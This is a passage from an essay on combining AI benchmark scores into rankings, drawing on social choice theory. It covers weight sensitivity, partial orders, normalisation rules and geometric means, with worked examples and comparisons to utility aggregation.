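where p is the score that a model gets on randomly labelled examples, such as 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions. This multiplies every model's score by α and adds the same constant to each, so α works as the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt do not connect this with Sen's theory, but they let each task's α range from ε to 1, which is exactly the set of weights in the test above.

In the running example, a small amount of label noise is enough to remove A's lead. If a tenth of the Exam questions get random labels, A's Exam score falls from 90 to 83.5 and B's from 80 to 74.5, so their totals are equal at 141.5.

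The formula is exact for average accuracy, but not for every metric. For example, a system that often outputs "yes" gets a higher F1 on random labels than one that rarely does, so the constant would differ between systems.

Zhang and Hardt applied the formula to seven benchmarks with 6 to 57 tasks each. They set ε to 0.01 or lower, which allows at least hundredfold changes in the relative size of two tasks' units. They then searched for the noise levels that would change the ranking most. The search can miss the worst case, so the largest possible changes may be larger than those they found.

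They measured the change, which they call sensitivity, in two ways: the share of all pairs of models that swap places, and the largest move by any single model as a share of the largest move possible.

They also measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models. To calculate it, we add up each model's ranks. In the running example, A comes first, second and third on the three tasks, so its ranks add up to 6. B's add up to 5 and C's to 7. If all the tasks agreed, the sums would be 3, 6 and 9. The more the tasks disagree, the closer together the sums tend to be. With n tasks and m models, diversity is

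W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ is the sum of the squared distances of these sums from their average. It is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are random. In the example, Σ is 2 and W is 0.89. Both measures of sensitivity are 1, the maximum, when ε is 0.01, because shrinking Exam and Coding a hundredfold reverses the whole order.

Across the benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs swapped and 0.77 with the largest move. Zhang and Hardt give full figures for GLUE, its successor SuperGLUE, and OpenLLM, a public leaderboard with six tasks:

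| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Shuffling a ranking at random reverses the order of half of all pairs of models on average. The worst noise therefore left OpenLLM's ranking slightly less like the original than a random shuffle would. GLUE's ranking was much more stable overall, but one of its 87 models moved about 62 places.

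Some correlation between diversity and sensitivity follows from the definitions. If every task puts two models in the same order, no change of weights can swap them, so a benchmark without diversity has no sensitivity either. Zhang and Hardt describe the relationship as a trade-off between diversity and stability. It is equally accurate to say that weights matter more when tasks rank models differently, which is not a defect in the tasks.

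Zhang and Hardt suggest that OpenLLM is more diverse than GLUE because its tasks are less alike and because it is easier to get a model onto the leaderboard. Their choice of models may also have contributed. They kept only the top 100 of thousands, and when models have similar averages, those that score higher on some tasks must score lower on others. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) show how much the choice of models can matter on the second version of the same leaderboard. Scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 selected models but about 0.5 among all 4,576. Sha and Zhao attribute most of this reversal to differences in model size.

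### Is label noise irrelevant?

Zhang and Hardt call label noise an irrelevant change because it preserves the models' relative performance on each task. It does keep the models in the same order and shrink all the gaps between them by the same factor. But Mara, who wants to know how often a model will succeed, also cares how large the gaps are. If 99 per cent of the labels on Coding were random, the gaps would be a hundred times smaller and detecting them would take roughly 10,000 times as many questions, so she would learn almost nothing about which model writes better code.

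Zhang and Hardt point out that randomising all of a task's labels is equivalent to removing the task. Removing Coding matters to anyone who needs a model for programming. Label noise is irrelevant to the comparison of models only if nothing fixes the relative sizes of the tasks' units, which is the disputed premise of the objection to averaging. The experiment can measure how much depends on this premise, but it cannot test whether the premise is true.

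They defend their choice of ε with a test on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. They randomly divided its 1,000 categories into 20 tasks and found that the ranking of 112 models was almost as stable as on a benchmark that repeats a single task. This confirms that a ranking can survive very large changes of weight when the tasks measure the same thing, but it is no reason to think that the units of two different tasks might really be off by a factor of a hundred.

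The weights that index designers choose usually differ by much less than a hundredfold. The heaviest test in the Artificial Analysis index counts three times as much as the lightest, and the Vals Index weights finance about sixteen times as heavily as tax. A hundredfold range therefore seems too wide to represent uncertainty about the right weights for one purpose, but it may be too narrow to cover what different users need, since some users should give a task no weight at all.

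The results for smaller changes give stronger reason to doubt the mean. With ε at 0.1, the largest moves on the seven benchmarks were between 0.18 and 0.71 of the maximum. With ε at 0.5, which allows only twofold changes, 13 per cent of OpenLLM's pairs still swapped and one model moved about 45 places. Few people could confidently say, even to within a factor of two, how many points on a common-sense test one point on a science test is worth.

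Any pair whose order reverses under some allowed weights fails Sen's test. So if we knew the relative units of OpenLLM's tasks only to within a factor of two, we would have to leave at least 13 per cent of the pairs unranked. The true share is probably higher, because a single set of weights is unlikely to reverse every pair that could be reversed.

Other researchers have tested modest changes to the weights and found more stability. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, tripled the weight of one category of marking criteria at a time and found the ranking of models fairly stable. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for different human languages, multiplied each of its six weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original, but among about 2,400 low-scoring languages,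 the typical language's rank varied over 514 places. As with GLUE, a ranking can look stable as a whole even when individual positions in it are unreliable.

### How often the leader changes

Sen's rule lets one unfavourable set of weights block a comparison, however unusual the set is. We could instead measure how often a ranking changes when we pick weights at random. Sha and Zhao did this for the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, drawing 10,000 sets of weights. When every way of dividing the total weight was equally likely, the leader changed in 38 per cent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once.

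If we allow all these weights, Sen's rule cannot rank any of the 23 models above another, because each beats all the others under some weights. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, so someone who wants a model for mathematics has many better options.

The figure of 38 per cent depends on how Sha and Zhao drew the weights, so it is not the probability that another model is really better. The leader changed in 12 per cent of the draws when they kept the weights close to equal, in 19 per cent when they allowed somewhat more variation, and in 63 per cent when they used very unequal weights. To interpret any of these figures as the share of users who would be better off with another model, we would need to know that users' needs vary in the same way as the random weights.

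Varying the weights also does not show whether the designers chose the right tasks. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Equal weighting therefore counts much the same ability twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader drops to fourth place. Sha and Zhao found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. No reweighting can account for a task the designers left out.

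### A leaderboard without a complete order

A leaderboard could report only the comparisons that hold for all reasonable weights. For the running example, it would depend on ε as follows:

| ε | What the leaderboard reports |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1 | A above B, and B above C |
| 0.54 to 0.90 | A and B above C, with no order between A and B |
| Below 0.54 | No order among the three |

Such a ranking is called a partial order. It is consistent, because if A beats B and B beats C for all the weights, then A also beats C for all of them. Adding another model does not change how the existing models rank against each other, since each comparison uses only the scores of the two models being compared.

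Leaving two models unranked is different from calling them equal. If A and B were equally good, A would become better than B as soon as it improved on every task. But if ε is 0.7 and A gains a tenth of a point on each task, the break-even value for A over B falls only to about 0.87, so we still cannot rank them. Listing A and B as joint first would therefore be misleading unless the leaderboard explained what the shared place meant.

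Some researchers already report which parts of a ranking depend on their weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models adapt their style to a prompt, found the same four models at the top and the same two at the bottom under every method it tried for combining its metrics. It attributes the order within the top three to the choice of weights. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) compares models on adding logging statements to programs. The same two models came first and second under all 512 variants of its scoring formula, but the order in the middle of the table changed. Someone looking for the best model can use such results without settling the weights, but would have to settle them to choose between two mid-ranked models.

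A partial order is especially useful when the metrics have no common unit. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha et al., 2026) compares 13 models by the running time, peak memory and energy consumption of the correct programs they write. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat on any of the three measures. Someone who wants efficient code can therefore choose it without deciding how to weigh seconds against joules. The choice is less clear for particular programming languages, since Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest Python and PHP on one of the two sets of problems.

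Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compare three algorithms for training neural networks on eight test problems. They measure the quality of the result after a fixed time and the time needed to reach a fixed quality. One algorithm ranks above another on a problem only if it is better by one criterion and no worse by the other. This gives a partial order for each problem, and instead of combining the eight orders, they identify the most and least typical. The least typical came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*. The simplest algorithm unexpectedly beat the other two on that problem, a result that an average over all eight would have hidden.

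Random error is another reason to leave models unranked. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups models into tiers because their scores partly depend on which questions happen to be in the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the top tier contains 13 models if we treat the problems as independent, but only 4 if we allow for similarities between problems from the same software project. A larger test would reduce this uncertainty, but we would still not know how much a point on one task is worth compared with a point on another. A leaderboard that combines several tasks may have to allow for both kinds of uncertainty.

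A partial order can also keep models on the list that nobody should choose. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 78 on Exam, 46 on Coding and 16 on Proofs. Each of the other three models is worse than D on at least one task, so if all positive weights are possible, none of them ranks above D in the partial order. But a weighted average of 30 per cent of A's scores, 30 per cent of B's and 40 per cent of C's is 79, 47.2 and 16.3, higher than D on every task. Whatever the weights on the tasks, at least one of A, B and C therefore has a higher total than D. A leaderboard meant to help people choose a single model could leave D out, even though no single model is better than D for everyone.

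The designers would still have to choose ε, and people may disagree about that as much as about the weights. They could avoid the choice by keeping the usual order and printing the break-even value between each model and the next. In the running example, the leaderboard would show 0.90 between A and B, and 0.54 between B and C. Readers who think the tasks' units might differ by a factor of 1.5 could then rely on B's lead over C but not on A's lead over B.

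## Normalising scores: ranges, variances and reference points

A designer who wants a complete ranking has to settle how much a point on one task is worth compared with a point on another. Normalisation settles this by a fixed rule. The designer subtracts some number b from every score on a task and divides the result by a positive number k:

new score = (old score − b) / k.

The choice of b does not affect a ranking by totals, but a larger k makes each point on the task worth less. The usual choices for k are the gap between the best and worst scores, the standard deviation of the scores, their mean, or the gap between two reference points such as chance and full marks. Applied to the running example, these choices produce three different orders:

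| What we divide each task's scores by | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mean score) | 49.3 | 49.0 | 45.0 | A, B, C |
| The range (total) | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.00 | B, A, C |
| The standard deviation (total) | 0.45 | 0.59 | −1.04 | B, A, C |
| The mean (total) | 2.78 | 2.88 | 3.34 | C, B, A |
| The gap between chance and full marks (mean, in per cent) | 48.2 | 46.8 | 41.7 | A, B, C |

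### The range rule for people

The range rule gives each person's worst option the value 0 and their best option the value 1. An option with utility u gets

(u − worst) / (best − worst).

Dividing each person's utilities by their range turns Ines's 10, 3 and 0 for the library, the pool and the car park into 1, 0.3 and 0, and Tom's 2, 8 and 0 into 0.25, 1 and 0. The pool wins with a total of 1.30, against 1.25 for the library. If we halve Ines's utilities first, her range halves too, so the result is the same.

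Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) report in *Fair Utilitarianism* that Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Others trace it to John Isbell (1959) and Frederic Schick (1971). In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) applied it to preferences over lotteries and proved that it is the only rule that meets a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. They mainly relax independence, so that the overall ranking may depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

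Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's theorem. They measure the strength of a preference as a difference in the chance of getting one's best option. Ines thinks the pool is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the library and a 70 per cent chance of the car park, so her preference for the library over the pool has a strength of 0.7. Tom's preference for the pool over the library has a strength of 0.75. The added condition is that if two people disagree about two lotteries with equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries are equally good overall. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the overall ranking already follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. With the added condition, a gain of 0.1 for Ines must cancel a loss of 0.1 for Tom, so their weights must be equal.

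The proof is short because the measure of strength already contains most of the assumptions the result needs. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow Robbins in calling this an ethical principle, and they describe their own arguments for the measure as contentious. Caradonna and Raines likewise find that relative utilitarianism is one of several ways to give people's utilities a common unit, and that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical argument.

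The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, we can compare people only by treating their best options as equal to each other and their worst options as equal to each other. Sevilla (2009) sets out the reasoning in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind*. Suppose that people's choices are the only evidence we may use, and that two people each have the option they would choose over everything else. No choice could show that one of them is better off, so we have to call them equally well off. The same applies to their worst options.

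According to Weintraub's summary in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman thought the range rule unfair and concluded that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub rejects Hausman's claim that the range rule is the only one available. Weintraub seems right, because we can also learn from choices about the options in between. One person's best option may be far better than all the others, while another person has several that are nearly as good. A rule could use this information and still be based only on choices.

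Sevilla objects to the rule for a different reason. It counts two people as equally well off when each has their best option, even if one is depressed and the other is happy. Anyone who accepts the rule as a measure of well-being therefore has to say that the depression does not matter.

The rule also gives people the same influence however much they have at stake. Suppose the town has room for either a ramp that would let Tom leave his house without help or a tree that Ines would quite like to look at. Tom's scores are 1 for the ramp and 0 for the tree, and Ines's are the reverse, so the two plans tie. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1957 with the example of a rich person and a poor person who face gambles over one dollar.

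Isbell and, later, Uzi Segal defended the rule as a matter of fairness. On their view, society should treat Tom's and Ines's best options as equivalent whether or not they would enjoy them equally, much as an election gives everyone one vote, however much they care about the result. This is a reasonable way to share power, but a council that adopts it cannot claim that the winning plan produces the most well-being.

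### The range rule for tasks

On a benchmark, the best model on each task gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The ranges in the running example are 20 points on Exam, 16 on Coding and 15 on Proofs. A's ten-point lead over B on Exam is therefore worth 0.5, and so is B's eight-point lead on Coding. These leads cancel, and B comes first because of its one-point lead on Proofs.

This ranking stays the same under every change of scale discussed so far. We can mark Exam out of 50, add 100 questions that all the models answer correctly, or replace some of the answer key with random labels as Zhang and Hardt's formula describes. Each change multiplies the gaps on a task and the task's range by the same factor.

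The drawback is that small differences can count for as much as large ones. Suppose Exam had 1,000 easy questions and the models scored 97.2, 97.1 and 97.0. Their rescaled scores would still be 1, 0.5 and 0. A lead of two questions, which could easily be luck, would affect the ranking as much as a lead of 20 percentage points. The ramp and the tree raised the same problem, but Isbell's defence does not apply here. Although we may owe Ines an equal share of influence whatever her stakes, we have no such duty to a test that no longer distinguishes between models.

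### Equal variance and equal say

The range depends only on the two most extreme options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, recommend a rule that uses all of them. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance:

(u − mean) / standard deviation.

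Cotton-Barratt and colleagues developed the rule mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct and wants to weigh the theories by how likely each is to be true. Each theory has its own scale of how good or bad an action is, and the units of these scales are as hard to compare as people's utilities. The researchers believe their arguments apply to people as well.

Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetrical as the range rule. For example, we could set each person's worst option to 0 and make the values of all their options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that we can choose between such rules by asking whether they give each theory or person an equal say, meaning equal influence over the decision.

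Sen's alternative fails this test. Suppose one person likes nine of ten options equally and dislikes the tenth, while another likes one and dislikes the other nine equally. Sen's rule gives 1/9 to each of the first person's good options and 1 to the second person's only good option. The second person therefore has nine times as much influence on any choice between a good option and a bad one, although their preferences are mirror images.

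The range rule treats these two people alike, but it gives too much influence to views that sort everything into two groups. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who gives a 1 per cent chance to a theory that forbids all lying and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, lying is as bad on the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Saving a family is tiny by comparison, so Sophie should tell the truth. Equal variance reduces the first theory's influence, because a theory that sorts its options into two widely separated groups has a large variance.

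To make "equal say" precise, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat utilities as coordinates. Ines's utilities are the point (10, 3, 0). Someone who is indifferent between all three plans is at a point such as (4, 4, 4), and has no influence on the decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a person's say by the distance to the nearest point of this kind. For Ines that point is (4⅓, 4⅓, 4⅓), and the distance is

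√(5.67² + 1.33² + 4.33²) ≈ 7.26.

Tom's distance is 5.89. For a given number of options, these distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalising the distances gives everybody the same variance. Ines's preference for the library over the pool is then worth 7/7.26, or 0.96, and Tom's opposite preference is worth 6/5.89, or 1.02, so the pool wins again.

The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the separate differences instead of squaring them, equal say requires equalising the average distance from the median. If we use only the largest difference, we get the range rule again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they do not think it is obviously correct.

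Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we are completely uncertain about how much weight each theory will have, and then give one theory slightly more. The theories have equal say if the expected benefit of the extra weight, by the standards of the theory that receives it, is the same for every theory. If we use the same scales to make the decision and to measure the benefit, only equal variance achieves this. If we consider only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, we have to equalise the average difference between pairs of options instead.

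Equal variance is the only rule that both arguments support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best of its kind. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked with them on the problem, gives a less favourable verdict, that "in a certain sense, this work failed". The arguments give good reasons to reject Sen's alternative but weaker reasons to prefer equal variance to the range rule, because that choice partly depends on which kind of distance seems most natural.

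Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They reply that without equal say, a theory that is almost certainly false could control every decision because it assigns enormous stakes to them. Similarly, if a benchmark's designers want every task to influence the ranking, equal variance prevents the task with the widest spread of scores from dominating. Such dominance was one of Zhang and Hardt's complaints about the mean.

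But designers may have no good reason to want this. Equal variance gives the 1,000 easy Exam questions as much influence as the range rule does, since scores of 97.2, 97.1 and 97.0 again have the same effect as 90, 80 and 70. Adding a duplicate coding test with the same results would still double the influence of coding. And the rule doesn't help Mara, who wants to know how many of her requests a model will get right, because it hides how far apart the models are.

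### When another model changes the order

The range rule and equal variance satisfy invariance without comparing people's units, and neither makes anyone a dictator. They avoid the conclusion of Sen's theorem by giving up independence, because k depends on all the options.

Suppose we replace C with a model E that scores 85 on Exam and 0 on both Coding and Proofs, while A and B keep their scores. The range rule now puts A ahead of B by 2.77 to 2.00, and equal variance puts A ahead by 2.37 to 0.44.

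E does better on Exam than C did, so the range there falls from 20 to 10 and A's normalised lead over B rises from 0.5 to 1. On Coding, the range grows from 16 to 56 and B's normalised lead falls from 0.5 to 0.14. Nobody would choose E, which is worse than A on all three tasks, but its presence determines whether A or B ranks first.

The plain mean does not have this problem. *Vote'n'Rank* built up the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards one system at a time, in random order. With mean scores, a new system never changed the order of two earlier ones.

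Dhillon and Mertens begin by quoting an argument that, for people, we should expect independence to fail. If comparisons between people must rest on their preferences alone, the only evidence that someone strongly prefers one option to another is how they rank both against further options. A rule that uses such evidence cannot be independent of those options.

This is a good reason to take other options into account, but it does not explain why the result should depend on which options happen to be on the list. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow rules, which normalise separately for each decision, from broad rules, which normalise across all the decisions a person might face. They prove that narrow rules can lead to cycles.

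Under the range rule, for example, if there are only two options, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. The rule then amounts to majority voting, so it can produce the same cycles.

A broad rule avoids such cycles and allows some decisions to matter more to a person than others. But we rarely know how an option compares with everything a person might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard of what is right, which need not be easy to apply, whereas people who run a leaderboard need a method they can use.

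One such method is to calculate k once, from a fixed panel of models, and keep it for all later models. New models can then score above 1 or below 0, but they cannot change the order of the old ones. The order still depends on which models are in the panel. B leads A if the panel contains A, B and C, but replacing C with E puts A ahead.

Another possibility is Gonczarowski and Segev's method, which would ignore E because A beats E on every task. A company then could not help A by submitting a deliberately weak model. But C would still affect the ranges because it is the best model on Proofs.

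People can also manipulate these rules by misreporting their preferences. If Ines pretends that the pool is worth nothing to her, the range rule scores the library at 1.25 and the pool at 1.00, and she gets the library. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator is vulnerable to lying. Benchmark tasks have no preferences to misreport, but a company can still manipulate the scores by choosing which models to submit.

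### Dividing by the mean

AgentBench tests language models as agents on eight tasks, which include operating a computer, querying a database, solving puzzles and shopping on the web. It uses a different k. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the benchmark's designers weight each task by the reciprocal of its mean score, which is the same as dividing every score on the task by that mean.

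This prevents tasks with high scores from dominating tasks with low ones, but it can give the low-scoring tasks too much weight. The mean scores in the running example are 80 on Exam, 48 on Coding and about 15.3 on Proofs, so a point on Proofs is worth more than five points on Exam. C comes first and A last, the reverse of the order by mean score.

Dividing by the mean protects a ranking against a change of unit but not against a change of zero point. If we mark Exam out of 50, the scores and their mean both halve, so the normalised scores stay the same. But if we add 100 questions that every model answers correctly, the mean rises from 80 to 90 and A's lead over B falls from ten points to five, so the lead divided by the mean drops from 0.125 to 0.056. The rule is therefore suitable only for scores with a meaningful zero. It would make no sense for correlations that can be negative, since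 their mean could be zero.

### Letting the scores choose the weights

Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, sets the weights through a game. One player chooses a mixture of tasks to minimise the score, while the other chooses a mixture of models to maximise it. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one. It then ranks the models by their average scores on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

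An advantage is that duplicating a task does not give it extra influence. But the first player can find the lowest scores only if scores on different tasks are comparable. In the running example, that player would put all the weight on Proofs, because every model does worst there. The models' order would then be C, B, A, and their scores on Exam and Coding would not matter. If we apply the range rule first, the player puts 31 per cent of the weight on Exam, 25 per cent on Coding and 44 per cent on Proofs, and all three models tie at 0.44.

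Lanctot and colleagues found the same sensitivity in data on eight AI agents that played 54 Atari games. With raw scores, the method would put all its weight on a skiing game, in which every agent scores below −10,000. It would do so regardless of how informative the game is. If the game's programmers had added 20,000 points to every result, all the weight would have gone to another game.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The method then used four of the 54 games, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that moves at random, it again used four games, but only one of the original four. On AgentBench, also after rescaling, it put 86.5 per cent of the weight on web shopping and the rest on a household task. GPT-4 was the best model on every task except web shopping, so it only tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

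Such a pessimistic rule is defensible if someone may face the worst possible mixture of tasks. Most users do not, and they would lose the information in the other 50 games. The method also still requires comparing units, because the scores have to be rescaled first.

### Reference points for people

We can also fix k in advance, using two reference points whose meaning does not depend on the options under comparison. For example, Fleurbaey and Zuber describe a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Adler to assign 0 to the worst option and 1 to life at the poverty line. Unlike the range rule, this works for incomes with no upper limit, where there is no best income to set to 1.

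Fleurbaey and Zuber object that Adler's version can favour the wrong people. Suppose the poverty line is £100 a week. Ines's utility rises in proportion to her income, while Tom's rises with the square root of his, which makes him more averse to risk. We set both utilities to 0 at no income and to 1 at £100. If Tom has £81 and Ines has £120, another pound adds about 0.0055 to his utility and 0.01 to hers. Maximising the sum of utilities therefore means giving the pound to Ines, although only Tom is poor.

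Fleurbaey and Zuber propose scaling utilities so that another pound is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. In the example, this doubles Tom's utilities, so another pound is worth 0.011 to him and still 0.01 to Ines. If people are averse to risk, each pound matters less to them the more they have, so this scaling makes a pound worth more to anyone below the line than to anyone above it.

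This rule satisfies independence, because the comparison of two plans does not depend on any third one. Halving Ines's scale also makes no difference, since we would rescale it again to match at the line. The rule therefore resembles Nebel's proposal to measure each person's gains against a standard. But Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that a pound is worth the same to Ines and Tom at £100 because they think the poor should have priority, not because the two people's preferences show it. Readers who share that view have a reason to accept the rule, but others will ask why a pound could not matter more to one person than to another at the same income.

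### Chance and full marks

For tasks, the most common low reference point is the score that a model would get by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the Exam questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. Its expected score is q + (1 − q)/4, so we can work back to q:

q = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

A's score on Exam falls from 90 per cent to 86.7, B's from 80 to 73.3 and C's from 70 to 60. The scores on Coding and Proofs stay the same, because guessing would score close to zero on them.

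This correction lowers every model's score on Exam but increases Exam's influence on the mean, because dividing by 0.75 stretches the gaps between models by a third. A's lead over B in the mean grows from 0.3 points to 1.4.

The correction makes sense for Mara, who will not give a model four options to choose from. If models either know an answer or guess blindly, the corrected score estimates how often they would answer correctly without the options. That assumption is too simple, because a model can often rule out one or two wrong answers. Even a perfect estimate of what a model knows would not determine how much a correct answer on Exam is worth compared with a correct proof.

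BIG-bench, the large collection of language tasks, used reference points of this kind. Before averaging, it rescaled each task's results so that a low score, such as the result of guessing, became 0 and a high score, representing very good performance, became 100. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face launched in 2024, similarly set chance to 0 and full marks to 100. This stretched the gaps between models' scores by a third on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, but by only a ninth on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. GPQA therefore gained influence relative to MMLU-Pro only because its questions have fewer options.

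Corrected scores stay the same when the marking scheme changes, because the reference points change along with the raw scores. If we mark Exam out of 50, for example, chance becomes 12.5 and full marks become 50. But corrected scores still depend on which questions are included. Adding 100 questions that all the models get right reduces A's corrected lead over B on Exam from 13.3 points to 6.7.

### Human performance

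Researchers who trained agents on Atari games needed reference points because the games award points on wildly different scales. The usual solution was the human-normalised score:

(agent − random play) / (human − random play).

A score of 100 per cent means that the agent did as well as a human tester. Scores for single games are easy to understand, but averages can mislead. Each score is divided by the tester's margin over random play, so an agent can score thousands of per cent on a game where that margin is small. DQN, an agent that DeepMind described in 2015, scored about 2,500 per cent on Video Pinball and roughly 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Video Pinball contributed about 51 percentage points to DQN's average over 49 games.

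Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues criticised such averages in 2021, and *Vote'n'Rank* cites their work for the point that leading systems may beat the others only on a few unusual tasks. Many researchers had switched to the median, but it can stay the same when an agent scores nothing on almost half the games. Agarwal and colleagues recommended averaging the middle half of the results instead. This limits the effect of extreme scores but does not justify treating the human tester's lead over random play as worth the same in every game.

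The choice of human reference group can also reverse a ranking. Suppose people average 80 on Exam and 60 on Coding, and we set chance to 0 and the human average to 100 per cent. If the people who took Proofs were mathematicians who averaged 90, the models' mean scores are 69.8 for A, 68.5 for B and 58.8 for C. If they were students who averaged 10, the mean scores are 99.4, 101.1 and 132.8, which reverses the order. The first comparison might be useful to someone deciding whether to replace a mathematician's work, and the second to someone deciding whether to replace a student's, but neither shows which model is better in general.

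The large indices of 2026 mostly average raw percentages. These also have reference points, which are no correct answers and all correct answers, and a user can defend them by the expected-success argument if the questions resemble the user's own. That argument does not apply to the Elo ratings in the Artificial Analysis index. The company's conversion in effect sets a rating of 500 to 0 per cent and 2,500 to 100 per cent, and neither rating corresponds to chance, human performance or a finished job.

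## Ratios and the geometric mean

Normalisation obliges a designer to choose what to divide each task's scores by. That choice makes no difference to the ranking if we multiply a model's scores together instead of adding them. The geometric mean of n positive scores is the nth root of their product:

(x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n).

| Model | Exam | Coding | Proofs | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
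| A | 90 | 48 | 10 | 43,200 | 35.1 |
| B | 80 | 56 | 11 | 49,280 | 36.7 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 25 | 70,000 | 41.2 |

C comes first and A last, the reverse of the order by mean score. If we mark Exam out of 50, all three products halve and the order stays the same. In general, suppose we multiply the scores on each task by a constant of its own, k₁ for the first task, k₂ for the next and so on. A model's product becomes

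(k₁x₁)(k₂x₂)…(kₙxₙ) = (k₁k₂…kₙ)(x₁x₂…xₙ).

The factor k₁k₂…kₙ is the same for every model, so it cannot change their order.

The geometric mean also satisfies independence, unlike the range rule. When *Vote'n'Rank* added new systems to two leaderboards, the earlier systems stayed in the same order under both the geometric mean and the plain mean.

The geometric mean still compares tasks with each other. Raising A's score on Proofs from 10 to 11 has the same effect as raising its score on Exam from 90 to 99, because both are increases of a tenth. Anyone who uses the rule assumes that equal percentage gains are worth the same on every task. We could weight the tasks differently by raising each score to a power before multiplying. With an exponent of 3 on Exam and 1 on the other tasks, A comes first. Changing the units would still not affect the order, whatever exponents we chose, so we cannot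 use invariance to decide which exponents are right.

### Utilities on ratio scales

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved a matching result for people. They assumed that each person's utility has a true zero, but that we may change each person's unit separately. If all utilities are positive, a continuous ranking that meets the strong Pareto principle has to follow a weighted product,

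u₁^a₁ · u₂^a₂ · … · uₙ^aₙ,

with a positive exponent for every person. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function.

Logarithms make the result less surprising. Since log(k·u) = log k + log u, changing the unit of a person's utility adds a constant to all of that person's log utilities, which is like moving their zero. When only the zeros were arbitrary, the rule that remained was a sum. The same rule applied to log utilities is a weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks options in the same order as a weighted product of the utilities.

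With equal exponents, the product is the Nash social welfare function. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose Ines and Tom will get the car park unless they agree on something else. Their gains are then the utilities used so far, and the product is 24 for the pool and 20 for the library. If we halve Ines's scale, the products become 12 and 10, so the pool still wins.

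However, the result depends on where the zero is. If failing to agree would leave Tom 10 points worse off than the car park would, he gains 12 from the library and 18 from the pool, and the library wins by 120 to 54.

The result also fails if some utilities are zero. Suppose one plan is worth 0 to Ines and 5 to Tom, and another is worth 0 to Ines and 8 to Tom. Both products are 0, although the second plan is better by the strong Pareto principle. Weymark and Tsui proved that no other continuous rule avoids this problem.

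Weymark and Tsui showed that if utilities can be negative, somebody must be a dictator, even if we require only that an option is better overall when it is better for everyone. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof, and we can follow its main step with two people.

Consider the plans that are good for Ines and bad for Tom. Separate changes of unit can turn any such plan's utilities into any other's, and they leave a utility of 0 unchanged. So either all these plans are better than a neutral plan, worth 0 to both, or all are worse. The same holds for plans that are bad for Ines and good for Tom. Now suppose that both kinds are worse than the neutral plan:

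1. A plan worth 0 to Ines and −1 to Tom is then also worse than the neutral plan, because some plan that is slightly better for both of them is worse than it.
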